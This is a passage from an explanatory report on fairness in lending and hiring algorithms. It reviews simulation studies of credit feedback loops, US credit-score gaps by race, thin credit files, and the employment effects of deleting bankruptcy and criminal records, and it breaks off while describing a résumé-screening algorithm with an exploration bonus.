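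They tested the model on the 2003 credit scores. They took the scores and repayment rates from the data but assumed the rates at which people become or stay qualified. When the leg-up effect was the same size for both races, demographic parity generally brought Black and white repayment rates together. Equal opportunity did so for some assumed rates and widened the gap for others. The gap grew when they assumed that Black borrowers were less likely both to become qualified and to stay qualified.

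The conclusion therefore depends on whether getting a loan really helps the borrower. Zhang and colleagues point to research on group lending in which training and good leadership among borrowers improved repayment. This supports giving borrowers help along with the loan, but it is weaker evidence that a loan helps by itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can reverse a conclusion.

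The gap between groups may keep changing even in the long run. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) presents a deliberately simple model in which two groups with equal advantages reach parity on average, but chance repeatedly opens gaps between them that later close. If one group has even a very small advantage through network effects, the gap can become permanent. A lender that reaches demographic parity one year could not assume it would last.

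### Testing hundreds of assumptions at once

One response to unknown numbers is to try many of them. She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, built a tool that simulates a system under every combination of chosen settings, repeats each simulation to average out chance, and then uses regression to find which settings matter most. Their lending study again began with the 2003 credit scores and covered 768 combinations of these settings:

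- the lender either sought profit alone or also followed equal opportunity;
- a default cost the lender between 3 and 10 times what it earned on a repaid loan;
- repayment raised a score by 8 to 20 points, and default lowered it by 16 to 40;
- scores responded to decisions in one of three patterns.

The gap between Black and white acceptance rates grew by 3.2 percentage points in the average simulation, and by 10 points or more in about 17% of the combinations of settings. The lender's rule accounted for 77% of the variation in how much the gap grew, with the gap growing less under the profit-seeking lender than under the one following equal opportunity. The lender's loss on a default, alone and in combination with its rule, accounted for another 17%. The size of the score changes had little effect.

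She and colleagues tested only score changes far below the 75 and 150 points in Liu and colleagues' simulation, so their finding that these changes mattered little may not hold for larger ones. This is an important limit because nobody has measured the changes well. The way they measured unfairness may also make the profit-seeking lender look better than it should. They compared each simulation's worst gap with its own starting gap, so a lender that starts out very unequal has less room to get worse. A group can still end up worse off under a lender whose large gap grew slightly than under one whose small gap grew a lot.

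She and her colleagues did not check their results against real lending, and they note that an experiment to do so would be ethically questionable. They point out that their finding agrees with the theory of Liu and colleagues, but this is limited support because both studies use the same credit data and similar assumptions about how scores respond.

### When rejected groups stop applying

All of these lenders face a steady supply of applicants, but in reality, people who expect a rejection may not apply. Palit and colleagues built a simulator, Eutopia, that accounts for this. It contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, and the lender is a program that learns by trial and error which applicants to approve.

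The number of applications from each group depends on its recent approvals and its average wealth. Recent approvals encourage more people in the group to apply, though the effect fades quickly. For every 1% that a group's average wealth is below the overall average, its basic application rate drops by 2%, down to a minimum of a quarter of the normal rate. A group that gets few loans therefore gains less wealth and less encouragement, and sends fewer applications in the next round.

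Palit and colleagues first tested lenders that follow fixed rules. A lender that approved everybody treated men and women identically, yet men's wealth ended up growing about ten times as fast as women's. Men started slightly richer, applied more and received more loans, and the wealth gap widened. The researchers then tested lenders that learn, including one that accounts for how its own decisions will change who applies. The table shows four versions of that lender. The wealth gap is nominally in thousands of dollars and was 13.2 at the start.

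| Lender's goal | Final wealth gap | Growth of men's wealth relative to women's | Profit (profit-only lender = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 4.7 times | 100 |
| Profit and equal opportunity | 1,087 | 4.0 times | 99 |
| Profit and equal wealth, self-adjusting weights | 72 | 1.06 times | 17 |
| Profit and equal wealth, fixed weights | 47 | 1.05 times | 65 |

The equal opportunity rule made little difference. The lender soon met the requirement and then pursued profit without the rule affecting its choices. It approved 65% of applications from each group, so an audit of its approval rates would have found no gap. But men sent in 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million. The share of women who got a loan in a given period peaked early and then fell to 1.8%, while the share of men rose to 12%. Nearly a quarter of the men and a fifth of the women never got a loan.

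Equal opportunity has this blind spot because a lender can apply it only to people who seek loans. The lender has no record of those who stop applying, so a group can look well treated however few of its members still apply.

The lenders that aimed for equal wealth did far better, because they missed their target whenever the gap reopened. The 65% in the last row of the table comes from a version in which Palit and colleagues fixed the balance between profit and equality at a value from earlier training runs. When the simulation adjusted the balance by itself, the lender kept only 17% of the maximum profit. A real lender would have to find the right balance without a simulator that matches its customers.

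The results are also fragile. Palit and colleagues doubled the strength of people's responses in the self-adjusting version. The average final gap rose from 252 to 1,201, and some runs kept it small while others did not. (The 252 averages the size of the gap in each run. The 72 in the table is lower because it lets gaps in men's favour and women's favour cancel out.)

### Why the simulations disagree

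She and colleagues found that a profit-seeking lender was better for long-run fairness, and D'Amour and colleagues found that such a lender did no long-run harm. In Eutopia, a profit-seeking lender was about as harmful as one following the equal opportunity rule. Much of the difference comes from the studies' assumptions.

| Study | Taken from data | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2003 credit scores and repayment rates by race | Points gained and lost, lender's losses, no effect of rejection |
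| Zhang and colleagues | 2003 credit scores and repayment rates by race | How acceptance and rejection change later qualification |
| She and colleagues | 2003 credit scores by race | Ranges for points gained and lost and for lender's losses |
| Palit and colleagues | Men's and women's characteristics and incomes in a public data set | Starting wealth, loan sizes, returns, default rates, who applies |

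In Liu and colleagues' model, a default harms the borrower, so lending too much is dangerous and a cautious lender does some good. In Eutopia, a repaid loan adds 17% of its value to the borrower's wealth, and a default leaves the borrower no poorer. This design rules out the harm that Liu and colleagues warned about. Palit and colleagues also calculated starting wealth from each person's predicted chance of earning more than $50,000, rather than measuring it.

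The accumulation formula helps explain why Eutopia's gaps grow so large. Nobody in the simulation spends down their wealth, retires or dies, so persistence is at least 1, and it rises above 1 because poorer groups apply less. Any starting difference then keeps growing, even under a lender that treats everyone alike. Real people spend their savings, so real gaps should grow more slowly and might level off. How far they grow depends on how many rejected people stop applying and for how long, and Palit and colleagues set those numbers by hand.

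## Credit scores in the records of 25 million Americans

The lending simulations had to assume how people's credit scores change over time. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) tracks those changes in real records. It links credit-bureau files to census answers and tax returns for more than 25 million people born between 1978 and 1985, and uses old tax returns to identify their parents. A second sample covers 1% of Americans of all ages. The credit files give a snapshot every four years from 2004 to 2020.

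Each file includes a VantageScore 4.0, which runs from 300 to 850 and predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any account in the next two years. The account could be a loan, a credit card or a phone bill that went to a debt collector. Credit bureaus may not use race, income, address or age to calculate the score.

The study covers credit scores, the first step in the process, and how long differences in scores last. It uses people's incomes to help explain missed payments, but does not estimate how a low score affects later income.

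### Gaps that appear by age 25

| Group | Average score in 2020 | 30-year-olds who had been 90 days behind in the past four years |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 746 | 20% |
| White | 719 | 36% |
| Hispanic | 670 | 50% |
| Black | 621 | 73% |
| Parents in the top fifth by income | 740 | 20% |
| Parents in the bottom fifth by income | 630 | 62% |

(The scores by parental income are for people aged 35 to 42.)

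Parental income doesn't account for the racial gap. Black people scored 75 points lower on average than white people whose parents had the same income rank. Scores also varied by hometown. Among white people from families at the 25th percentile of income, the average score was 719 for those who grew up in Brooklyn and 629 for those from Indianapolis. Men and women had almost identical scores.

In 2020, the credit score gap between Black and white Americans was 95 points at age 25, 97 at age 30 and 92 at age 60. These figures come from different people at each age. But the gap at age 40 was 91 points in 2004 and 94 in 2020, so it has changed little between generations of borrowers.

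Individual scores also persist. Bakker and colleagues sorted people in their twenties into fifths by their 2008 score. The second and fourth fifths were 134 points apart that year and still 122 points apart in 2020. This would mean a yearly persistence of about 0.99 if nothing had added to the gap. But people kept missing payments, so some of the 2020 gap was new, and the persistence of an old difference must be lower.

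At age 30, 94% of Black Americans have a credit file, compared with 91% of the whole population, and they average 10 accounts to white people's 11. To see which differences account for the gap in credit scores, the researchers reweighted the Black sample to match white people's files on one characteristic after another. Matching the use of parents' credit cards removed 12% of the gap, matching the age and type of the first account removed another 1%, and matching late and missed payments removed a further 65%. Most of the early payment problems involved unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills, which averaged $984 among Black 30-year-olds who had any.

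### Two tests with opposite answers

The score is not calibrated across racial groups. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell 90 days behind on payments in the next four years, compared with 47% of white and 39% of Asian borrowers. The score therefore understates the differences in repayment between the groups. Bakker and colleagues estimate that taking race into account would widen the score gap between Black and white people from about 100 points to 130.

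VantageScore found no such problem in its 2022 analysis. The company did not know people's race, so it inferred race from the racial make-up of their ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues got the same result when they inferred race this way, but not when they used people's own census answers.

Their other test compares the earlier scores of people who later had the same repayment outcome. Among people who did not fall 90 days behind between 2016 and 2020, Black people had started with scores 75 points lower than white people. Among those who did fall behind, the difference was 39 points. Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, reports from an earlier version of the study that Black 25-year-olds with no missed payments before or after their scores were recorded had scores over 30 points lower than similar white people. That gap shrank by more than half by middle age.

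Invented numbers show how a score can flatter a group by the first test and shortchange its reliable members by the second.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 700 | 80 | 40 |
| … of whom repay | 72 (90%) | 32 (80%) |
| People with a score of 600 | 20 | 60 |
| … of whom repay | 10 (50%) | 24 (40%) |
| Average score of everyone who repays | 688 | 657 |

At either score, group B repays less often than group A, so a lender that relies on the score will overestimate how often group B repays. Among people who repay, however, group B's average score is 31 points lower, because a larger share of them have the lower score. If the lender accepts only people with a score of 700, it accepts 88% of the people in group A who would repay and 57% of those in group B, which is an equal-opportunity gap. Lowering group B's scores would improve calibration but widen this gap.

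### Income, wealth and childhood

Lower incomes are an obvious explanation for missed payments. To estimate how much they explain, Bakker and colleagues multiplied two numbers:

part of the gap explained = (change in repayment per step of income rank) × (gap in income rank).

For each percentile higher they ranked in income, people were 0.35 percentage points less likely to fall behind on payments. Black and white people in their twenties were about 16 income percentiles apart, so income accounts for 0.35 × 16 = 5.6 points of the 37-point gap in repayment, or 15%. Tracking each person's income year by year raised this share to 19%, and adding wealth raised it to 33%. The researchers conclude that income and wealth explain at most 10 to 35% of the repayment gaps by race, parental income and hometown.

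The researchers call these upper limits because people with higher incomes tend to have other advantages that also help them pay on time. The limits aren't firm, though, because the wealth data come from a survey of about 7,200 people, and errors in survey answers would make wealth look less important than it is. Yearly income also doesn't show whether someone went a month without pay. When the researchers looked at repayment between 2016 and 2020 and used all income since 2004, income alone accounted for 36% of the gap between Black and white people and 45% of the gap by parental income. Among about 4,100 people who earned over $300,000 in every year from 2004 to 2008, the gap between Black and white people was still 37 points.

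Childhood exposure explains more, about 52% of the differences between hometowns. This estimate comes from comparing children who moved between the same kinds of counties at different ages. Each extra year in a county where repayment was 1 percentage point higher raised a child's own adult repayment rate by about 0.02 points. So if the new county's rate is 10 points higher, a child who arrives at birth will end up about 5 points more likely to repay than someone who arrives at 25.

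Families who move early may differ from those who move late, so the researchers also compared siblings. The younger sibling, who had spent more of childhood in the new place, was affected more, and the estimate hardly changed, at 50%. Moves made before a child was born, or after about age 25, made no difference to the estimate. Controlling for the child's adult income reduced the effect by only about a tenth.

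This is good causal evidence about hometowns, but weaker evidence about race. Children's repayment moved mainly towards that of their own racial group in the new county, which suggests that growing up where the racial gap is small narrows it. Nobody yet knows what children pick up from a place that changes how they repay. Scores on a financial literacy quiz explained almost none of the gap. Children who grew up where people often defaulted on car loans, as in North Texas, became more likely to default on car loans in particular. The researchers think that children may learn local habits of managing money, though they call this only suggestive.

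### Could a low score cause missed payments?

A low score could cause missed payments through an outcome loop, since risky borrowers pay higher interest. In a simple model of a competitive lender from the same study, the interest rate must cover expected losses:

1 + interest rate = (1 + lender's cost of funds) / (1 − share lost in a default × chance of default).

If a lender's funds cost 5% and it loses half the debt in a default, a borrower with a 20% chance of default pays about 17% interest, and one with a 50% chance pays 40%. If the higher rate pushes people into default, a biased score will look accurate.

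Such a loop probably did not start the gap. People begin to miss payments in their early twenties, before most have large debts, and mainly on phone and utility bills, which have the same terms for everyone. Moving to a new county as an adult also does not change repayment, although it should if local lenders' terms were the main cause.

A feedback loop could still sustain the gap. In survey data, Black borrowers pay interest rates 2.3 percentage points higher on car loans than white borrowers with the same income, though lower credit scores probably explain some of the difference. A costly car loan leaves less money for the phone bill, even if the phone company treats everyone alike. The childhood effect could also partly reflect past lending decisions, since parents' credit may affect how their children grow up and what those children later earn. Parents' credit scores statistically account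 for about a third of the gaps in children's repayment.

Bakker and colleagues leave the effect of scores on repayment to future work and acknowledge that it could alter both of their fairness tests. Measuring this effect requires a change in people's scores that is unrelated to their finances, such as the removal of an old bankruptcy from their files.

### Thin files

A thin file is a credit record with too few entries to predict repayment well. Lenders can reject people with thin files simply because they can't tell which of them would repay.

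In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied the accuracy of credit scores among US mortgage applicants, using credit files for 50 million people. They got around the selective-labels problem by checking whether rejected applicants kept up with their other debts, such as car loans and credit cards. On a standard measure of how well a score ranks defaulters below non-defaulters, the credit score did 7% worse for minority applicants and 9% worse for the poorest quarter. The measure is 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect ranking. It was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two.

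A simplified version of their model shows why accuracy matters. The lender's best estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (chance suggested by the file) + (1 − w) × (average for the applicant's group).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more informative file. Suppose the group average is 80% and the lender approves anyone with an estimate of 90% or above. An applicant whose file suggests 95% gets an estimate of 92% if the file is thick (w = 0.8), and the lender approves the applicant. If the file is thin (w = 0.5), the estimate is 87.5% and the lender rejects the applicant because the file contains less information, even though nothing in it is worse.

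Thin files can also help weak applicants. If the lender required only 75%, someone whose file suggested 70% would be estimated at 72% and rejected with a thick file, but estimated at 75% and approved with a thin one.

Noise may explain some of the calibration result. When a score is imprecise, people with the same score tend to repay at rates closer to their own group's average. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations, noise alone reproduced the pattern of one group falling behind more often at the same score. Bakker and colleagues report that a 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's paper finds no miscalibration among mortgage applicants. They suggest that lenders' extra checks on applicants could explain why their own results for the whole population differ.

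Better software would not solve the problem. Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and gave minority applicants more weight in training, but neither change narrowed the accuracy gap. Differences in what the credit files contained, including short histories, past defaults and few types of loan, explained about half of the gap. The rest was mostly among people with no past defaults and may reflect less stable incomes, which make a first default hard to predict.

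They then estimated what would happen if scores were equally precise for everyone. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. Equal precision would raise minority approvals by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. Nearly half of the increase would come from fewer mistaken rejections. Approvals of low-income applicants would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better information would also lead lenders to reject some risky borrowers they now approve.

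This calculation covers one round of mortgage decisions and assumes that applicants do not change their behaviour. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) shows in theory that they might. Making an already precise test more precise can tempt weaker candidates to work at looking good, which makes the test less accurate. Scores based on thin credit files are far from that precise, so the warning applies more to later improvements than to the first ones.

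Blattner and Nelson suggest that thin credit files can perpetuate themselves, because people who can't borrow can't build up a record. But they did not follow anyone through this cycle. Bakker and colleagues found that Black and white 30-year-olds have almost the same number of accounts on average, which suggests that the cycle is not the main source of the overall score gap. The two results are compatible, because one group can have a larger share of very thin files even when the averages are similar.

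### Loan officers and algorithms

Human lenders are also biased. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid about 0.08 percentage points more interest on mortgages to buy a home and 0.07 more on refinancing. The home-purchase difference adds about $150 a year on a $200,000 loan, and these borrowers together pay at least $450 million a year in extra interest. Algorithmic lending did not eliminate the differences in loan terms.

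*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) compared lenders' decisions with the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, which do not use race. The study covered only people who applied for a mortgage. The systems approved minority applicants less often, mainly because those applicants had lower credit scores and more debt relative to their means. Such risk factors also explained most of the difference in lenders' rejections. They left a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points, at least part of which was due to risks that the researchers could not observe directly. Replacing loan officers with an algorithm would therefore remove little of the disparity in mortgage approvals, since most of it comes from the records that both rely on.

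Discretion seems to matter more in car lending. Butler, Mayer and Weston (2023) found that lenders approved Black and Hispanic applicants for car loans 1.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with similar credit. They found no such gap for credit cards, where offers are more standardised.

But information from outside the credit file can also protect applicants. Blattner and Nelson used their model to simulate mortgage lenders who knew only an applicant's score, and not their home equity or anything a loan officer learns by talking to them. Mistaken rejections became more unequal, and minority and low-income applicants fared worse. A lender that automated its decisions using only the score could therefore remove a biased loan officer and still reject more good borrowers from these groups.

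## What happens when a bad mark is deleted

People with low credit scores tend to have other problems, so it is hard to tell whether the score itself harms them. Legal time limits on records make it possible to test this. In the United States, a bankruptcy stays on a credit report for seven or ten years, and then the credit bureau deletes it. The person's income, debts and habits are the same as the day before, but the file looks better. If a bad record holds people back, their circumstances should improve after it is deleted.

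Almost every industrialised country limits how long credit bureaus can keep bad marks (Bos and Nakamura, 2014, *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*). Economists call the resulting deletions a natural experiment, because a rule made for reasons other than research changes one thing for some people at a known time and leaves others as a comparison.

Most of the marks are accurate, so these studies test whether a bad record causes harm, not whether it was fair. They measure the third link in the chain, the effect of a decision on a person's prospects, and follow people for at most about three years after a deletion.

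### Bankruptcy flags in the United States

Most Americans who go bankrupt use one of two procedures. Under Chapter 7, they give up any property above a protected amount, and most of their debts are canceled. Under Chapter 13, they keep most of their property and repay part of the debt over three to five years. Credit bureaus delete a Chapter 13 bankruptcy from a credit report after seven years and a Chapter 7 bankruptcy after ten.

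Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2016), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, used the three years in between, when Chapter 13 filers had lost their flag and Chapter 7 filers still had theirs:

effect of deletion = (change for Chapter 13 filers) − (change for Chapter 7 filers).

The comparison works even if the two groups differ, as long as their outcomes were moving in parallel before the deletion, and most were. The study used about 300,000 credit files and the earnings records of 3.5 million people, all aged 30 to 54 seven years after filing.

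| Outcome | Average before deletion | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 594 | +9.4 points in the first year, +2.2 in the third |
| Credit card limits | $2,784 | +$1,328 after three years |
| Credit card debt | $1,819 | +$781 after three years |
| Share with a mortgage | 41.0% | +2.0 percentage points in the first year |
| Share with a wage job | 87.5% | −0.2 percentage points after three years |

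Card limits rose by almost half, but the change in employment was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates rule out gains of more than about 0.4 percentage points in employment or 0.4% in earnings. The effect was no larger for non-white workers, or for people whose flags were removed during the 2008–2011 slump.

Dobbie and colleagues studied people whose flags had just come off, when the researchers could still see the bankruptcies but lenders and employers could not. Among people with the same credit score, those with a hidden bankruptcy were 5.2 percentage points more likely to miss a credit card payment in the next three years than those who had never filed, whose rate was 19.3%. Among people starting jobs in the same industry at similar pay, a hidden bankruptcy made almost no difference to who was still in the job three years later. An old bankruptcy is therefore useful information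 for a lender but of little use to an employer, at least if staying in a job is a fair measure of doing it well. This may explain why lenders care about the flag and employers ignore it.

Many employers still buy credit reports. In a 2010 survey that Dobbie and colleagues cite, 58% of employers that ran credit checks did so only after making a job offer, and 80% had hired someone with bad credit.

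Eleven states have restricted employers' credit checks since 2007. Dobbie and colleagues found that the bans had no effect on people who had gone bankrupt four to six years earlier. But they report that one study found employment rose by 1.9 to 3.3% in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, while another found that the bans made it harder for Black people to find work. All of these estimates are shaky because most of the bans came in around the time of the Great Recession.

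### Borrowing to start a business

More credit could raise incomes without any help from employers if people used it to start businesses. Herkenhoff, Phillips and Cohen-Cole (2021), in *The Impact of Consumer Credit Access on Self-Employment and Entrepreneurship*, linked credit reports to tax and earnings records in 11 states. They followed more than 200,000 formerly bankrupt people and compared each person before and after the flag came off. Unlike Dobbie and colleagues, they had no comparison group that kept its flags.

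The share of people who were self-employed did not change measurably. The share who became self-employed rose by 0.16 percentage points in the year of deletion, on a base of about 3%, but this soon faded. The share who owned a firm with employees for at least two years rose by a quarter, but that is only 0.05 percentage points, or five extra owners in every 10,000 people. Firm owners borrowed about $40,000 more after deletion than owners did before it, a rise of a third. Some of this difference may reflect who chose to start a firm once credit was available.

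Herkenhoff and colleagues criticise the larger study, by Dobbie and colleagues, for working out deletion dates from court filings. In their own credit reports, many flags came off earlier or later than expected under the rules, and wrong dates would push an estimate towards zero. But Dobbie and colleagues checked the timing in credit files and found that nearly all the flags of people who had completed bankruptcy came off on schedule. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because where the two studies measure the same thing, Herkenhoff and colleagues' estimates fall within the larger study's margin of error.

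An earlier version of the paper, *The impact of consumer credit access on employment, earnings and entrepreneurship* (Herkenhoff, Phillips and Cohen-Cole, 2017), reported that people without a formal job were more likely to find one after a bad mark was deleted, and that they found work at larger, better-paying firms. Dobbie and colleagues also found a small rise in job-finding, but the result depended heavily on the statistical method.

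### Defaults in Sweden

Swedish credit bureaus keep a default on file for three years. Until October 2003 they cleared old defaults only on 31 December, so someone who defaulted in February had the mark for almost four years. Then a computer upgrade let them delete each default exactly three years after it was recorded. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, studied 15,232 people who had used pawnbrokers, had defaulted in 2000 or 2001, and had no new default in the following 20 months.

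| Default recorded | Average time on file |
|---|---|
| February–May 2000 | 3 years and 6 months |
| August–November 2000 | 3 years and about 2 weeks |
| February–May 2001 | 3 years |
| August–November 2001 | 3 years |

People who default in spring may differ from those who default in autumn, and the economy changes from year to year. The study removes both differences by subtraction:

effect = (early 2001 − early 2000) − (late 2001 − late 2000),

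where each term is that group's change in employment once the three years were up. This gives the effect of having a mark for about five and a half months less.

The share of people with work all year rose by 2.8 percentage points in the year of deletion, from a base of 43%. The share with any wages rose by 3 points, and this gain was still there a year later. Wages rose by about $480, equivalent to roughly $1,000 for a full year without the mark, or 7% of these people's average earnings. Self-employment fell, probably because many had been self-employed only for lack of a job.

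Employment may have risen because employers stopped rejecting people, or because the extra credit helped people find and keep work, for instance by paying for a car repair. Swedish lenders can see how many defaults a person has, but employers see only whether there are any. After deletion, credit rose only for people with many defaults, while employment rose about equally for people with few and with many. People with few defaults gained jobs without gaining credit, which points to employers' checks as the explanation. The evidence is only suggestive, since people with many defaults also differ from those with few in other ways.

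The gains went mainly to people with 11 or fewer years of schooling. People who had been out of work for most of the previous three years saw no clear gain. Bos and colleagues suggest that a long spell without work already puts employers off, so a clean credit record adds little.

### Why the results differ

The Swedish estimate for employment is at least seven times the largest gain consistent with the American study's results. Credit checks are common in both countries, so how often employers run them is unlikely to explain the difference. Bos and colleagues report that 47% of American firms check applicants' credit, and that the Swedish employers who do so account for about 37% of the workforce.

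The Swedish marks were three to four years old, and the American ones were seven. Most of the Americans already had jobs, so they could show an employer recent work. Fewer than half of the Swedes had worked all year, and many had little education, so a credit mark may have mattered more for them.

Dobbie and colleagues favour another explanation, that bad credit is rarer in Sweden than in the United States, so a mark makes a person stand out more. Fewer than 1% of Swedish households were behind on a loan other than a mortgage in 2008, while about 21% of American households were late on a debt payment in 2007. Nobody has compared old and new marks in the same country and among the same kind of people, so we can't tell how much each difference matters.

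### Clearing criminal records

Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024) studied both new and old marks in *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, linking court records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and one Texas county to tax returns. The next table shows what happened after a first charge, adjusted for age and the state of the economy. A misdemeanour is less serious than a felony, and "not convicted" mostly means that the court dismissed the charge.

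| First charge | Had a wage job two years before | One year after | Five years after | Change in average wages after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour, not convicted | 76.8% | 74.5% | 71.6% | −12% |
| Misdemeanour, convicted | 77.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | −15% |
| Felony, not convicted | 71.9% | 65.7% | 65.2% | −17% |
| Felony, convicted | 69.0% | 56.5% | 58.7% | −38% |

These losses are not all due to the record. A charge can coincide with addiction or illness, some convicted people went to prison, and many people later faced further charges. Among people with no convictions whose last charge was a misdemeanour, employment was only 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points lower two years after that charge.

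If the record itself were still costing people jobs, employment should rise when it disappears. Agan and colleagues tested this in three ways.

Federal law bars background-check companies from reporting charges that are more than seven years old and did not lead to a conviction, for jobs paying under $75,000. The companies seem to obey. In one company's records of 11 million charges, none of the non-convictions was more than seven years old. Yet employment did not rise when charges reached the seven-year limit. Few employers could have found the older charges another way, since fewer than one in ten said they searched court records themselves.

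Maryland has a similar limit for convictions, covering jobs that pay under $20,000. Employment there did not rise after seven years either, and its trend was similar to that in states without such a limit.

Pennsylvania began automatically sealing records of charges that did not lead to conviction in 2019. People who owed court fines had to wait, so they serve as a comparison group. Among people aged 18 to 25 with no convictions, sealing had no detectable effect on employment, even for charges only about 18 months old. However, the pandemic began during the sealing and may have hidden a benefit.

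The exception was gig work, such as driving for a ride-hailing app. The share of people doing it rose by 0.4 percentage points after the seven-year mark, from 0.3%. Gig platforms check criminal records but rarely ask about previous jobs. The rise came mainly from people with convictions, and it also appeared in states that allow companies to report old convictions, so the platforms may have applied their own seven-year rule.

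*The Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and Koustas, 2024) examines a smaller change in California, where voters reclassified some felonies as misdemeanours. Officials in San Joaquin County then went through old convictions in an order based partly on surnames. The study found no gain in employment for people whose convictions were reduced without a request from them. Telling a random selection of these people about the change made no difference.

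People who had probably asked for the reduction did do better, but their employment had already been rising, according to the Cato Institute's *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, a brief based on the same research. They may have applied as part of a wider effort to find work. Studies that look only at people who apply to clear their records therefore probably overstate the benefit. Supporters of automatic sealing still expect it to help. Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety* (2026) describes record-sealing laws as improving employment, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the Pennsylvania results.

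### Harm that continues and harm already done

Deleting a mark after seven years can show whether it is still doing harm, but not whether it did harm when it was new. The accumulation formula shows how much the early and later harm can differ. In the formula, b is the income that a mark costs someone directly in a given year, through rejections that year, and the gap is how far the person's income has fallen below what it would have been without the mark. Deletion sets b to zero from then on but doesn't remove the existing gap. The next table uses invented costs and a persistence of 0.9.

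| Direct cost of the mark | Gap after 7 years | Gap after 10 years, mark kept | Gap after 10 years, mark deleted at 7 | Measured effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 5% of income in each of the first two years, then nothing | 5.6% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 0 |
| 1% of income every year | 5.2% | 6.5% | 3.8% | 2.7 points |

A study of deletions would find no effect both for a harmless mark and for one that had reduced its owner's income by over 5% by year seven. If the income losses come early, only early deletion helps. In the second row, deleting the mark after one year would have cut the income gap at year seven from 5.6% to 2.7%.

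Agan and colleagues think criminal records work like the second row. Someone loses a job or a job offer because of a new charge, then has a gap in their work history or moves into temporary work that doesn't lead to a better job. Later employers see the weak work history even after the charge is cleared. This is called scarring, and it would explain why clearing a record helped with gig work and little else.

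Agan and colleagues' survey of people who make hiring decisions supports the idea that marks matter most when they are new. Half said they would not hire a qualified applicant who had faced a misdemeanour drug charge in the past year, even without a conviction. For seven-year-old drug and theft charges without a conviction, the share was 15 to 25%. The survey asked about hypothetical applicants, but in an earlier experiment they cite, real employers were 4 percentage points less likely to call back applicants who reported a misdemeanour arrest without a conviction.

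The Pennsylvania result is harder to interpret. Scarring may happen so fast that 18 months is already too late for sealing to help, or the record may have mattered less than whatever else was going wrong in the person's life. There is weak evidence in Agan and colleagues' data that quicker sealing helps Black defendants. For them, the projected gain in employment was 2.7 percentage points for a brand-new charge and shrank as the charge aged, but the estimate is imprecise and no charge in the study was that recent.

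Dobbie and colleagues cite earlier research in which Chapter 13 bankruptcy protection raised employment by 6.8 percentage points over five years. They infer from their own results that a bankruptcy flag does little harm by comparison. But they measured the harm from flags that were seven years old, and a newer flag could do more.

Deleting records earlier also deprives employers of more useful information. In the Texas data, people with a recent charge were much more likely than others to face another charge within five years, even if the court had not convicted them. Six years after their last charge or conviction, people with records were no more likely to commit a crime than anyone else.

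## A résumé-screening algorithm and the value of a first job

The deletion studies suggest that a rejection is most harmful early, before a person has much work history. One reason is that employers learn how good people are mainly by watching them work. Someone every employer rejects loses both the pay and the chance to prove those employers wrong. Hiring therefore has the same selective-labels problem as lending, because employers see the performance only of people they hire. Exploration, which here means hiring some applicants the algorithm would reject, might help.

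### Three ways to choose whom to interview

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested exploration on the records of a Fortune 500 company that received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Its recruiters screened applicants by reading their application forms, without meeting them, and rejected 95%. Only about one interview in ten led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires.

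Li and colleagues built two algorithms and worked out whom each would have interviewed from January 2018 on, given the same number of interviews as the recruiters. The standard algorithm used earlier interviews to predict each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and chose the applicants with the highest chances. The other made the same prediction and added a bonus for uncertainty. Both retrained on new results after every 100 applicants.

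| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Women's share | Interviews that lead to a hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Algorithm with exploration bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

The standard algorithm would have tripled the recruiters' success rate, but it would have selected fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews. The algorithm with the bonus did better than the recruiters on both measures, even though nobody had programmed it to increase diversity. The company therefore didn't have to choose between better hires and a more diverse set of interviewees, as the standard algorithm's results alone would suggest.

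Exploration seems to have reduced the success rate at first, when the bonus algorithm's rate was 5 points below the standard algorithm's. The two rates were about equal by the end of the period, but the estimates are too noisy to establish a trend.

### How the bonus works

The algorithm scores each applicant as follows:

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × uncertainty.

To measure uncertainty, the algorithm compares the applicant's characteristics with the average of the people already in its interview data. A difference counts for more if the characteristic hardly varies in those data, because the algorithm then has few cases to learn from. Multiplying the uncertainty by 1.96 puts the score at the top of a 95% confidence interval, so the algorithm ranks people by how good they could plausibly be.

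The real calculation uses every characteristic at once. With a single yes-or-no characteristic, such as a philosophy degree, the uncertainty about someone who has it is

√((1 − q) / (n × q)),

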